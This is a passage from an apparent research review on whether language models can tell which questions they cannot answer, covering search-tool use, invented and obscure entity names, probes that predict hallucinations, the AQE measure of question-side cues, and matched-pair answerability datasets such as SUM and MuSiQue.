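The version of GPT-5 mini that Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested searched on 78% of Kale's old facts and 87.5% of the new ones. This gap is about 10 points, compared with about 90 in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's results. The most likely reason is that Kale's old facts are much more obscure than textbook knowledge. Without searching, GPT-5 mini got 99% of the textbook questions right, but only 52% of Kale's old facts. Much of the difference in search rates between news and textbook questions may therefore come from how specific the questions are.

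Kale's results also give better evidence of self-knowledge than the contrast between news and textbooks does. Combining the search counts with the accuracy without search gives search rates for GPT-5 mini of about 97% on the old facts it got wrong without search and 60% on those it got right. Every question in the set refers to a past time, so a time reference can't explain this difference, but the obscurity of the subject might, since an obscure organization is hard for any model. These rates also call for some caution because Kale's counts for two larger models contradict the accuracy reported for those models.

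Some news questions are not knowledge gaps either. Without a search tool, the five models were right 69% to 79% of the time when they chose to answer a news question, compared with 25% for guessing among the four answers. A reader who knows roughly what gold costs in India can identify gold from the price in the question about the precious metal. In the question about Monster Beverage, the correct answer is the latest of the four dates.

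### Invented countries

Invented entities avoid the problem of dates. Wagner used the same templates to ask Gemma 2 2B ordinary factual questions about invented countries and prominent real ones, so the questions differed only in the country's name.

The model's confidence in its answer separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.90, far better than on SelfAware. According to Wagner, this is because the model is less confident about countries it recognizes as fictional, but answers philosophical questions and questions with false premises fluently.

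A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 on the questions about real and invented countries, and one trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Wagner takes this as evidence of a shared signal for answerability, because the country questions have none of SelfAware's philosophical vocabulary. But SelfAware's answerable questions often name well-known people and places, while its unanswerable ones mostly don't. A probe could learn to associate familiar names with answerable questions, which alone would help it distinguish real countries from invented ones. The results also come from a single small model.

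### Odd names and unfamiliar names

Whether an unfamiliar name is a surface cue is debatable. By definition, a surface cue involves no check of knowledge, but a model that searches its memory for a name and finds nothing has made such a check. Similarly, a person asked about a country they have never heard of will probably say so without consulting an atlas.

Unlike an unfamiliar name, an odd name may look invented to any reader, whatever they know, because of its spelling or combination of words. "Liechtenstein" has an unusual spelling but is familiar to most models, while "Wilson Brown" is an ordinary name but unfamiliar to a model with no record of such a person. Wagner's invented countries differ from the prominent ones in familiarity and may also differ in oddness, so the 0.90 could reflect either difference.

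Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, separated the two by adding a third group. The dataset has famous, obscure and invented Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names of each kind. Brzezinka asked four Polish language models who or what each name referred to, and measured how concentrated the models' activations were before the answer began.

| Athletes compared | AUROC across the four models |
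|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 |
| Famous and obscure but real | 0.97–1.00 |
| Obscure but real and invented | 0.70–0.82 |

The activations separated famous athletes from obscure ones at least as well as they separated famous athletes from invented ones. Famous and obscure athletes both have real Polish names, so this should not have happened if the activations reflected only how odd a name looks. The last row shows that the activations also carry some information about whether a name is invented. Brzezinka treats 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper limit on the effect of odd names, because the models may have come across a few of the obscure athletes.

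A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), reports more mixed results. Probes separated real from invented Polish names in all four model families. In the two families adapted to Polish, the probe's score also rose with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In the other two, Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11. Since the names were the same, spelling can't explain the difference between families. But a probe that detects invented names and barely responds to popularity may be detecting how odd the names are, so a result from one family can't be assumed to hold for another.

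Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, labelled films, songs, cities and basketball players separately for each model. An entity was known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for features that matched these labels using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate components. One feature in Gemma 2 2B responds to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan", but also to "Wilson Brown" and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", which are both made of ordinary words. The unknown-entity features also responded more often to songs released after the models' training data ended.

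Ferrando and colleagues also showed, with stronger evidence than a probe can give, that the model uses this information. When they strengthened the feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused to answer when asked about a well-known basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.

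Chat models' behaviour gives some further support. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 names by recombining parts of real ones and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of over two trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Two readers found them about as plausible as rare real names, although a few, such as "triathlon at the Shooting Championships", still look odd. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention on invented names correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare real names, but at only 0.322 with abstention on common ones. If oddness were the main trigger, abstention on invented names should not match abstention on rare real names so closely. Part of the first correlation may reflect some models being more cautious than others, though that should raise the second one too.

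So I would not count unfamiliarity as a surface cue, provided that the result also holds for ordinary-looking names.

### Prominence and a small negative result

A signal of familiarity might still track only how famous something is, which is largely a property of the question. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models which of two names they recognized better. Their rankings mostly reflected general fame, correlating at about 0.6 with how widely a group of models knew the names and at about zero with how well the model itself had done on the names it knew.

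Wagner tried to control for prominence in a separate experiment that used only real countries. The "unknown" countries were places such as Nauru and Comoros, which Gemma 2 2B probably has less information about. A detector built from sparse-autoencoder features picked them out with an AUROC of 0.98 on questions about capitals. The detector still reached 0.96 on 30 groups of questions matched for population, where Wagner's measure of prominence no longer predicted the label.

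This largely rules out odd names, but fame is harder to exclude. Population is a poor guide to how much people write about a country. For example, Iceland has fewer inhabitants than Comoros but probably appears far more often in English text. Wagner also chose the unknown countries from lists of less prominent places before running the model, so the labels reflect an assumption about Gemma's knowledge.

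The same experiment casts doubt on whether answer confidence had detected missing knowledge. For capitals, output uncertainty scored only 0.55 at picking out the obscure countries, while confidence scored 0.90 on invented ones. If confidence fell wherever Gemma lacked knowledge, it should have fallen in both cases. Either the invented names lowered confidence for some other reason, or Gemma had learned more about Nauru than Wagner assumed. The two tests also had different formats, so the comparison is only suggestive.

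In *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, Du (2026) found no clear signal for factual questions. Du wrote ten pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, such as the currency of Japan and the currency of Atlantis, or the capital of France now and in 2050. The method averages a model's activations over the answerable questions and measures how far each question lies from that average. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.71, but chance could easily produce a difference that large (p = 0.36 to 0.57). An AUROC above 0.5 is expected even without a signal, because each answerable question helps to set the average and therefore starts out closer to it.

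Du argues that the sample was large enough, since ten pairs of mathematics questions had shown a significant effect. But that result shows only that ten pairs can reveal a large effect. With ten questions of each kind, an AUROC near 0.7 has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so the study can't rule out a signal as strong as the 0.76 that Wagner's probe reached. Atlantis is also a poor test of unfamiliarity, because it is fictional but famous.

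### Familiar names, missing facts

A model can recognize a name without knowing the facts about the person. Brzezinka's smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly but gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous ones. The largest, with 11 billion, gave fully correct answers about 19. Some errors were invented honours, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

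The Polish models' answers also didn't reflect the information in their activations. The models refused only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people. The prompt's request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals but didn't prevent them. With the same prompt, Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones.

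Models' answers also depend on how the question is worded. The six main models that Jung and Gonen tested treated an invented name as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% when asked what it meant. Asking what a name means assumes that the thing exists, as most questions from real users do.

A model that recognizes Monster Beverage can't tell from the name that its information about the company's share price is out of date. The phrase "in the past year" is a better reason to search.

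## Datasets for predicting which questions a model will get wrong

A model can recognize the name Robert Lewandowski and still invent honours for him. To find its knowledge gaps directly, researchers can ask it every question in an ordinary factual dataset, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a classifier to predict the marks. Seo and colleagues call this task hallucination prediction. Their classifier must predict the mark before the model answers, usually by probing the activations at the point where the answer will begin.

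Labels that record whether a model answered each question correctly depend on the model, unlike SelfAware's labels. But a predictor may still succeed without any information about what the model has stored, because models get some kinds of question wrong more often than others. Seo and colleagues therefore distinguish question-side information, such as a question's subject or format, from model-side information, such as whether the model has stored the fact needed to answer it.

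### Cues that survive the new labels

Incomplete answer keys create one surface cue. ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts, asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so the correct answer "mathematics" is marked wrong. Many people have worked in several fields, so a predictor can learn to expect a wrong mark whenever a question asks about someone's field. Completing the answer key would remove this cue. Mintaka, a set of questions written by crowdworkers, largely avoids it by adding details that leave only one answer. For example, one question asks for the director of *Goodfellas* who also studied film at New York University.

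A question's subject is a cue because models answer questions about some subjects more accurately than others. On ParaRel, Llama-3-8B gets nearly every question right in some subject areas and nearly every question wrong in others. If a model answered 90% of science questions and 20% of history questions correctly, and a dataset had equal numbers of both, a predictor that only recognized the subject would have an AUROC of 0.85, although it couldn't tell which questions within each subject the model would get wrong.

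Question format matters because some answers are easy to guess. Llama-3-8B got 73% of Mintaka's yes-or-no questions right, compared with 40% of those that ask for a number. Seo and colleagues also mention questions whose answers change over time, such as Barack Obama's age, and they expect that there are other cues no one has found yet.

The strength of these cues varies greatly between datasets. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on running language models on local devices, trained a classifier to predict a model's errors from the text of the questions. It reached an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. BBH's tasks look different from one another, so the classifier could learn which tasks the model was bad at. MedQA's questions look similar, and the model's success depends more on whether it knows the relevant medical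 fact.

### Subtracting what the question gives away

Since nobody can list all the cues, Seo and colleagues estimate their total effect with a measure they call the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. Let s be the large model's activations, which contain question-side information s_Q and model-side information s_M. Let A(·) be the score of a classifier trained on whatever is in the brackets. Seo and colleagues want A(s_M), but they can only measure A(s), because the two kinds of information are mixed together in the activations. They assume that the contributions add:

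A(s) ≈ A(s_Q) + A(s_M)

so that

A(s_M) ≈ A(s) − A(s_Q)

To estimate A(s_Q), they give the same questions to Sentence-BERT, a small model that, like SimCSE, turns each sentence into a list of numbers. It has 22.7 million parameters, about 1/350 as many as Llama-3-8B. A second classifier learns to predict Llama's errors from these numbers, s′, and its score is the AQE:

AQE = A(s′)

model-side remainder = A(s) − A(s′)

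The method assumes that Sentence-BERT extracts the same simple information from a question as Llama does. It also assumes that Sentence-BERT stores very few facts, and that whether it stores a given fact is unrelated to whether Llama does. If so, Sentence-BERT can be used to identify a history question but not to determine whether Llama stores the answer.

The additive formula can't hold for AUROC. A classifier with no information scores 0.5, so two useless sources would add up to a perfect 1.0. The remainder still measures how much the probe beats the encoder, but it isn't the score that model-side information would achieve alone.

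Seo and colleagues present AQE as a special case of Shapley analysis, a method for dividing a joint result among contributors. A full Shapley value averages each contributor's gain over every order in which they could be added. AQE uses only one order, with the question first. It therefore credits the question with anything that could be predicted from either source.

### ParaRel, Mintaka and Explain

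Seo and colleagues tested the measure on several datasets, first with the same subject areas in the training and test data, and then with different ones. The table gives AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100 for Llama-3-8B. The Mintaka figures leave out yes-or-no and numerical questions.

| Dataset | Subjects in training and test | Probe | Encoder (AQE) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Same | 88.76 | 82.61 | 6.15 |
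| ParaRel | Different | 70.34 | 57.55 | 12.79 |
| Mintaka | Same | 75.70 | 64.06 | 11.64 |
| Mintaka | Different | 72.79 | 61.62 | 11.17 |
| Explain | Same | 84.68 | 69.40 | 15.28 |
| Explain | Different | 68.55 | 61.89 | 6.66 |

On the ordinary version of ParaRel, the probe scores 88.76 using Llama's activations. The small encoder scores 82.61 without them, only 6.15 points lower, so it achieves 84% of the probe's gain over guessing. The probe's score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the activations reveal what Llama knows.

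When the training and test questions come from different subject areas, neither classifier can learn how Llama performs on the test subjects. The encoder's score then drops by 25 points and the probe's by 18, so the gap between them doubles to 12.79 points. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes rely more on information from the model when the cues in the question are weaker.

The other two datasets don't support this as a general rule. On Mintaka the remainder hardly changes, and on Explain it falls by more than half. Explain asks for a description of something, such as Simone Biles or the Battle of Gettysburg, and an answer counts as wrong if it contains any factual error. With Llama-3-70B the results again point in opposite directions. The remainder rises from 3.90 to 15.37 on ParaRel and falls from 16.00 to 8.87 on Explain. (The paper prints 2.90 for the first of these, but its own scores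 give 3.90.)

Seo and colleagues attribute the result on Explain to probes generalizing poorly to long answers. They may be right, but the 15.28 points could also include question-side information that the encoder was too small to extract. For example, a large model may encode that a name belongs to a minor video game character, while Sentence-BERT encodes only that it relates to games. AQE would count the difference as model-side even though any large model could supply it. This would account for the Explain probe losing 16 points when the subjects changed, while the encoder lost only 8.

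Changing the subjects between training and testing also removes different cues from each dataset. ParaRel's subject areas are kinds of fact, such as a person's field of work, so separating them removes the typical wording of each kind and the effect of its incomplete answer key. Explain's questions all have the same wording apart from the name, and its split trains the classifiers on books, films, music and sports and tests them on history, geography, politics and video games. ParaRel's larger drop in AQE may therefore reflect how its subject areas are defined.

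### What a point is worth

As with Wagner's probes on SelfAware, the same lead means more when the baseline is already high. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, use a measure that allows for this when they compare probes:

share of the gap closed = (probe − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

By this measure, the table shows the probe closing 35% of the gap on ParaRel when the subjects are the same and 30% when they differ, so its advantage shrinks slightly instead of doubling. The share falls from 32% to 29% on Mintaka and from 50% to 17% on Explain. With the 70B model, the share on ParaRel rises, but only from 28% to 33%.

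This measure has its own weakness, because it assumes that a perfect score is possible. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends estimating the best score that the available information allows and using that as the ceiling. In one experiment, Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for a quantity the task required. When the data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered about the same share of what was available (78% before the change and 82% after), so the drop in its score reflected less informative data rather than a worse representation in the model.

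The ceiling for ParaRel is unknown. If it were 90 on the new subjects and 100 on the old ones, the share would rise from 35% to 39%. The doubling of the remainder is therefore weak evidence about whether probes rely more on model-side information when the subjects change.

### Training on both sources at once

Subtracting the encoder's accuracy from the probe's can also miss information completely. Suppose that a model's success depends only on the subject for half of a dataset's questions and only on the model's memory for the other half, and that the activations contain only the memory part. The encoder predicts the first half correctly and is at chance on the second, while the probe does the reverse, so both have an accuracy of 75%. The difference is zero, even though the activations contain all the information that the encoder lacks.

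Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed a solution in *Conditional probing*. They train one classifier on the baseline and another on the baseline and the activations together, then subtract the first score from the second. In the example above, the combined classifier would score 100%, a gain of 25 points. Real activations do contain information about the question, so the loss from simple subtraction is probably smaller than in this example. But a probe has only a few thousand questions to learn from and may not extract all of that information.

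Seo and colleagues could apply this to AQE by training a classifier on Llama's activations together with the encoder's output. They did combine the activations with Llama's confidence, and also tested confidence alone. To measure confidence, they told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities it gave to possible first tokens. On ParaRel, confidence alone had an AUROC of 69 with the original subjects and 73 with the new ones, where the probe had 70.

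This is better evidence of model-side information than the remainder is, because a single number can encode little about a question's subject and its success doesn't depend on subtracting an imperfect baseline. The number could still reflect how common the subject is in Llama's training data. On Explain, it reached only about 62 on the new subjects.

### Fame and known weaknesses

The encoder's score of 69.40 on Explain has to come from the names, because nothing else in the questions varies. The encoder may have learned which categories Llama does well on, or it may detect how famous the named thing is. Models tend to answer better about well-known things, and *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024) treats popularity as an established predictor of how well they do.

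*Embedding-Informed Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) found that after the first layer, Llama 2 7B's representations already reflected how often a name occurs in text. A classifier used these representations to decide whether the model needed to look something up, and using later layers instead brought no obvious improvement. Ashuach and colleagues gave a model only the names and nouns from each question. Probes on the resulting activations kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing on three factual datasets.

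If fame predicts knowledge in every model, it is reasonable to count it as question-side information. But AQE counts only as much of it as Sentence-BERT detects. Any further information about fame in Llama's activations ends up in the remainder and looks like self-knowledge. Adding a measure of popularity, such as Wikipedia page views, to the encoder's input would help correct this.

A subject's popularity affects recall more for some models than for others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured how much models could recall about subjects of low, medium and high popularity. Recall rose with popularity from 0.34 to 0.47 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.35 to 0.47 for DeepSeek V3.2, but stayed at about 0.09 for Llama 4 Scout. A predictor that relied on popularity would therefore have to learn how much it matters for each model.

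The same is true of subject areas, which is a problem for the definition of question-side information. Seo and colleagues write that AQE involves no information about the large model, but it includes some, because the encoder's classifier trains on that model's marked answers. If Llama were weak in history and another model strong, classifiers trained on their errors would make opposite predictions about the same history question.

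Whether these facts amount to self-knowledge is debatable. Most people would call it self-knowledge when someone says "I'm bad at history." Seo and colleagues reply that a person who is bad at history may still know about Abraham Lincoln and can feel that they do, whereas a predictor based on subjects would predict that they fail. This is a good reason to want more than a record of strong and weak subjects, but it shows only that such self-knowledge is coarse.

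A more useful question is whether the model can predict its errors better than an outside observer can. A student does not need special access to their own mind to know they are bad at history, since a teacher with their old exams can tell too. The encoder is in the teacher's position. On this reading, a high AQE shows that an outsider could make most of the same predictions, but leaves open whether the model has self-knowledge.

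### Predicting one model's errors from another

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. They take this as evidence that models have little special information about their own correctness.

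These two figures are weak evidence for that. Llama3-70B answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be as accurate as either model. If neither predictor beats that baseline, comparing their accuracy can't show whether one has better information. AUROC would be a better measure.

Ashuach and colleagues reply most directly to Seo and colleagues. They trained probes to predict one model's errors from its own activations, and other probes to predict the same errors from another model's activations on the same questions. The second set of probes is a much stronger baseline than Sentence-BERT, because the other model is about the same size as the first and also stores many facts. The three main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

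On the full datasets, only Gemma's own activations gave a clear advantage, and only on factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a similar advantage for the others. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so activations that predict whether Qwen will answer correctly will usually predict whether Llama will too.

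They therefore kept the training unchanged and tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, each model's own activations did better on all three factual datasets. In a comparison that added a larger Qwen model, the three main models had advantages of 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. There was no consistent advantage on mathematics. This makes sense if the difference comes from stored facts, since any model can estimate the difficulty of a mathematics problem from its text.

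The result is good evidence that a model's activations contain some model-side information that another model's activations lack. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because the models disagreed on these questions. Any information in the other model's activations about its own success therefore points to the wrong answer about the model being predicted, which lowers the outside probe's score. Even so, the published differences imply that the models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, so they could barely use the model-side information.

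In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's activations before it solved mathematics problems. The probe predicted the model's success with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF, so it used more than vocabulary. But another model's activations might have done just as well, so the gap of 0.20 can't all be attributed to self-knowledge. On a separate set of competition problems, the probes tracked how hard students found a problem (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) more closely than how often the model solved it (0.40 to 0.64). Much of the information in the activations was therefore about the problem. The probes still predicted failures better than the student difficulty scores did, so they weren't just measuring human difficulty.

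### Llama may be unusual

Seo and colleagues tested only two models, both from the Llama 3 series. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gives a reason to doubt that their figures hold for other model families. Kazei trained probes to predict errors on PopQA, a set of factual questions about people and things of varying popularity, and compared the probes' accuracy with that of the best of four baselines that used only the question.

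| Model | Probe's lead over the best baseline |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points |

Kazei suggests that training explains the difference. Meta included a training stage that taught Llama 3 to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe nothing similar. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the larger Qwen model is bigger than the Llama model. Kazei's baselines are simpler than Sentence-BERT, so these leads may be larger than the remainders that AQE would give. But a model-side remainder measured on Llama may well be too high for other models.

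### Two answers to the same question

The most reliable way to remove question-side information is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. A model that samples its answers will sometimes get a question right once and wrong another time, and nothing in the question can explain the difference. This method only works for probes that use some of the response. It can't work for the predictors that Seo and colleagues study, because the activations before the first word are the same for both answers.

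*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) used a probe to predict whether Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs each token through its layers four times, would solve logic puzzles correctly. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. Across different questions, the model's confidence and simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the probe. In 73 pairs of right and wrong responses to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. The margin of error is about 10 points, so this is clearly better than guessing.

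The probe therefore detected something other than difficulty. However, a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, which suggests that much of what the probe detected was already visible in the text. Kirin's tests on school mathematics and on a second version of Ouro were inconclusive.

Even a signal taken from the model rather than the question may track the model's opinion of an answer instead of the answer's correctness. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected right answers that a model later rejected and wrong answers that it later endorsed. Lu built a probe from the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers, without using the model's judgements. When applied to a new subject, the probe ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones in all eight tests. Such a probe can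 still predict errors well because the model's opinion is usually correct, but it fails on the errors that the model is confident about, which a user would most want it to catch.

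## Matched pairs and rewrites that remove the cues

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question rules out cues in the question's wording. Tests of answerability can't make quite as clean a comparison, because the label can't change unless the question or its passage does. Researchers can still keep that change small, or choose it so that the cue no longer matches the label.

### Two directions for a rewrite

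"What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" contains two cues, "will" and a distant date. One kind of rewrite removes the cues but keeps the "unanswerable" label: "Name the fastest form of transportation at the midpoint of this century." Nobody knows the answer to this version either, so a model that abstained on the original should abstain again. If it names a maglev train, "will" or "2050" probably contributed to its earlier abstention, although it may have misread the new wording. If it still abstains, it can do so without those two cues, but it may have relied on another.

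The opposite rewrite keeps the cue but makes the question answerable, as in "What age will someone born in 2000 turn in 2050?" (The answer is 50.) A model that still abstains has probably reacted to the cue. A correct answer shows only that "will" and "2050" aren't enough to make the model abstain on an easy question.

Combining the two rewrites separates the effect of the cue from the effect of the label.

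| | Unanswerable | Answerable |
|---|---|---|
| With the cue | What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050? | What age will someone born in 2000 turn in 2050? |
| Without the cue | Name the fastest form of transportation at the midpoint of this century. | Name the fastest form of transportation in regular use today. |

Suppose a model abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions with the cue and 60% of those without it. For answerable questions, the rates are 30% with the cue and 5% without it. The cue raises abstention by 25 to 30 points, while unanswerability raises it by 55 to 60. The model uses the cue, but most of its success comes from something else.

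A contrast set is a test set made by slightly editing examples so that their labels flip. FalseQA is close to one, since it pairs each false-premise question with a corrected version. *To Answer or Not to Answer?* (2022) trained a reading model on each question alongside a paraphrase with the same answer and a slightly distorted version that the passage no longer answered.

Rewrites that keep the label can also reveal cues outside the question. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that offering an "Unknown" option raised abstention on answerable items by 34.5 points. Changing only the format of the question had about a tenth of that effect. When the models had to explain these abstentions, at least 94.6% of the explanations attributed the abstention to the question, although every question had an answer.

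### SUM: a problem loses a fact

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, built SUM by having OpenAI's o3-mini edit competition mathematics problems to make them unanswerable. The model could delete a needed fact, make one vague, add an unrealistic condition, ask about something not in the problem, or delete the question. It could also decline to edit a problem.

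One original problem takes every 1,000-element subset of the numbers from 1 to 2015 and picks out the smallest element of each. The average of these smallest elements is a fraction p/q in lowest terms, and the problem asks for p + q. For subsets of size k from the numbers 1 to n, the average is

(n + 1) / (k + 1) = 2016 / 1001 = 288 / 143

so the answer is 288 + 143 = 431. In the edited version, the subsets come from "the set of some positive integers". Now n is missing. If the numbers ran from 1 to 3002, the average would be exactly 3 and the answer would be 4, so the problem has no single answer.

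The two versions share their subject and almost all of their words, so a classifier can't rely on the difference between trivia and philosophy that it can use on SelfAware. It could still use the word "some" as a cue if o3-mini often replaced exact values with vague ones.

### MuSiQue: a passage loses a paragraph

MuSiQue questions require facts from more than one paragraph. One example in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* is the question of which county the chess player Ye Rongguang was born in. One paragraph gives Ye's birthplace as Wenzhou, and another mentions a church in Yongjia County, near Wenzhou.

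In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) made the unanswerable versions difficult by replacing the paragraph needed for one step with the paragraph closest in meaning to that step. Kamiński and colleagues followed this design and used every question twice, once with all its supporting paragraphs and once with one of them replaced by the most similar paragraph that didn't contain the answer to that step. For the question about Ye, the replacement might be another paragraph about Wenzhou that names no county.

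Any cue must therefore be in the passage, for example if the new paragraph fits less well with the others.

Du and Hu built the opposite kind of pair from SQuAD 2.0, with one answerable and one unanswerable question about the same paragraph. Their 800 pairs control for the passage's topic and style, but the crowdworkers' questions still differ, so the word "never" can reveal the label.

### How a word classifier can score 0.24

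The TF-IDF classifier of Kamiński and colleagues scored 0.94 on SelfAware, but 0.48 on MuSiQue and 0.24 on SUM. Their probes' within-dataset scores, averaged over SUM, another mathematics dataset, SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware, were between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model. Without SelfAware, where the probes scored about 0.995, the averages would be roughly 0.92 to 0.97. The probes beat TF-IDF by at least 0.44 on every mathematics and reading dataset, so they scored at least 0.92 on MuSiQue.

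A score of 0.24 is well below chance, probably because one half of a pair was often in the training data and the other in the test data. This is an inference. Kamiński and colleagues balanced the classes in each of five parts and tested on one part at a time, but they don't mention keeping pairs together.

Suppose the training data contains the unanswerable version of a problem about a speech that Julie is preparing. "Julie" and "speech" appear in few other problems, so the classifier learns to associate them with the unanswerable class. The answerable version, which is in the test data, contains the same words, so the classifier gives it a high score for being unanswerable. If the two versions were swapped, the classifier would give the unanswerable version a low score.

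With five parts, about 80% of test items have their twin in the training data. A classifier that only gave each item its twin's label could rank an unanswerable item above an answerable one only by chance, when neither item's twin was in training. Neither twin is in training for about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of comparisons, and the classifier would rank half of those correctly, so the AUROC would be about 0.02. A weaker version of the same effect might produce a score of 0.24.

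So 0.24 doesn't prove that SUM has no surface cues. A word such as "some" could help the classifier while the shared words hurt it more. Likewise, the 0.48 on MuSiQue could reflect a real cue offset by the split. The safest conclusion is that neither dataset has a vocabulary cue strong enough to overcome this handicap, whereas SelfAware probably does.

The probes were tested on the same splits, so shared topics should have lowered their scores too. Their high scores are therefore stronger evidence that they detect something that differs within pairs, which could be the missing information or a trace of the edit.

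Keeping twins together would solve the problem. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) does this with UNK-VQA, a set of edited questions and images, by assigning every version of an original question to the same part of the data. Kamiński and colleagues similarly kept all the turns of a conversation together in a separate experiment on dialogues. Another option is to count how often a classifier ranks the unanswerable version above its twin.

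### Pairs as a source of better directions

If matched pairs remove irrelevant differences, directions computed from them should control abstention better. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested this on Qwen3-4B. They used a language model to turn part of each question into a slot, then filled the slot in two ways. "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" became a question about an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. Removing the year from "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" made the question ambiguous, because more than one film has that name.

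For each kind of question, Itai and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction from 64 pairs, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations. Adding it in the middle layers made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Directions computed from separately collected questions had consistently smaller effects, even though the researchers scaled all the directions to the same length.

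This is consistent with the second kind of direction partly reflecting differences in style. But the same slot-filling procedure produced both the training pairs and the 128 test pairs for each kind of question, which gave the matched directions an advantage. A test on separately collected questions would be fairer.

The slots can also contain cues. The real and invented novels come from different datasets, so their titles may differ in style as well as in familiarity. In the film question, the answerable version contains its own answer, 2006.

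### Transfer as a test for artifacts

Testing a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on is a check for artifacts, because a cue that exists only in the training dataset shouldn't help on another. This test also avoids the problem of split twins. It works only if the second dataset doesn't share the cue, which is why transfer from SelfAware to KUQ was uninformative.

Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and applied them unchanged to others. The ranges cover six models.

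| Training and test data | Why the questions are unanswerable | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SUM and UMWP, both directions | Mathematics problems lack information | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, both directions | Passages lack the answer | 0.77–0.90 |
| SelfAware to SUM | Nobody knows; problems lack information | 0.46–0.57 |
| KUQ to SUM | Nobody knows; problems lack information | 0.45–0.74 |

Sun, Yin and colleagues introduced UMWP, a dataset of 5,200 mathematics questions, in *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models Based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*. It isn't fully independent of SUM, because Shi and colleagues based SUM's five types of edit on it. A probe could therefore transfer by recognizing a kind of edit that both datasets contain. Vocabulary is unlikely to explain the transfer, though, because TF-IDF scored at most 0.56 on UMWP and so learned little that could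 carry over to SUM.

Transfer between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue is stronger evidence, because a probe that learned only the habits of SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers would score 0.5 on MuSiQue.

The failure of SelfAware probes on SUM is harder to interpret. The model may represent "nobody knows" and "a number is missing" differently, in which case even a perfect SelfAware probe would fail on SUM. But scores rose on some models once Kamiński and colleagues removed what word counts could predict, so SelfAware's vocabulary probably explains part of the failure on those models.

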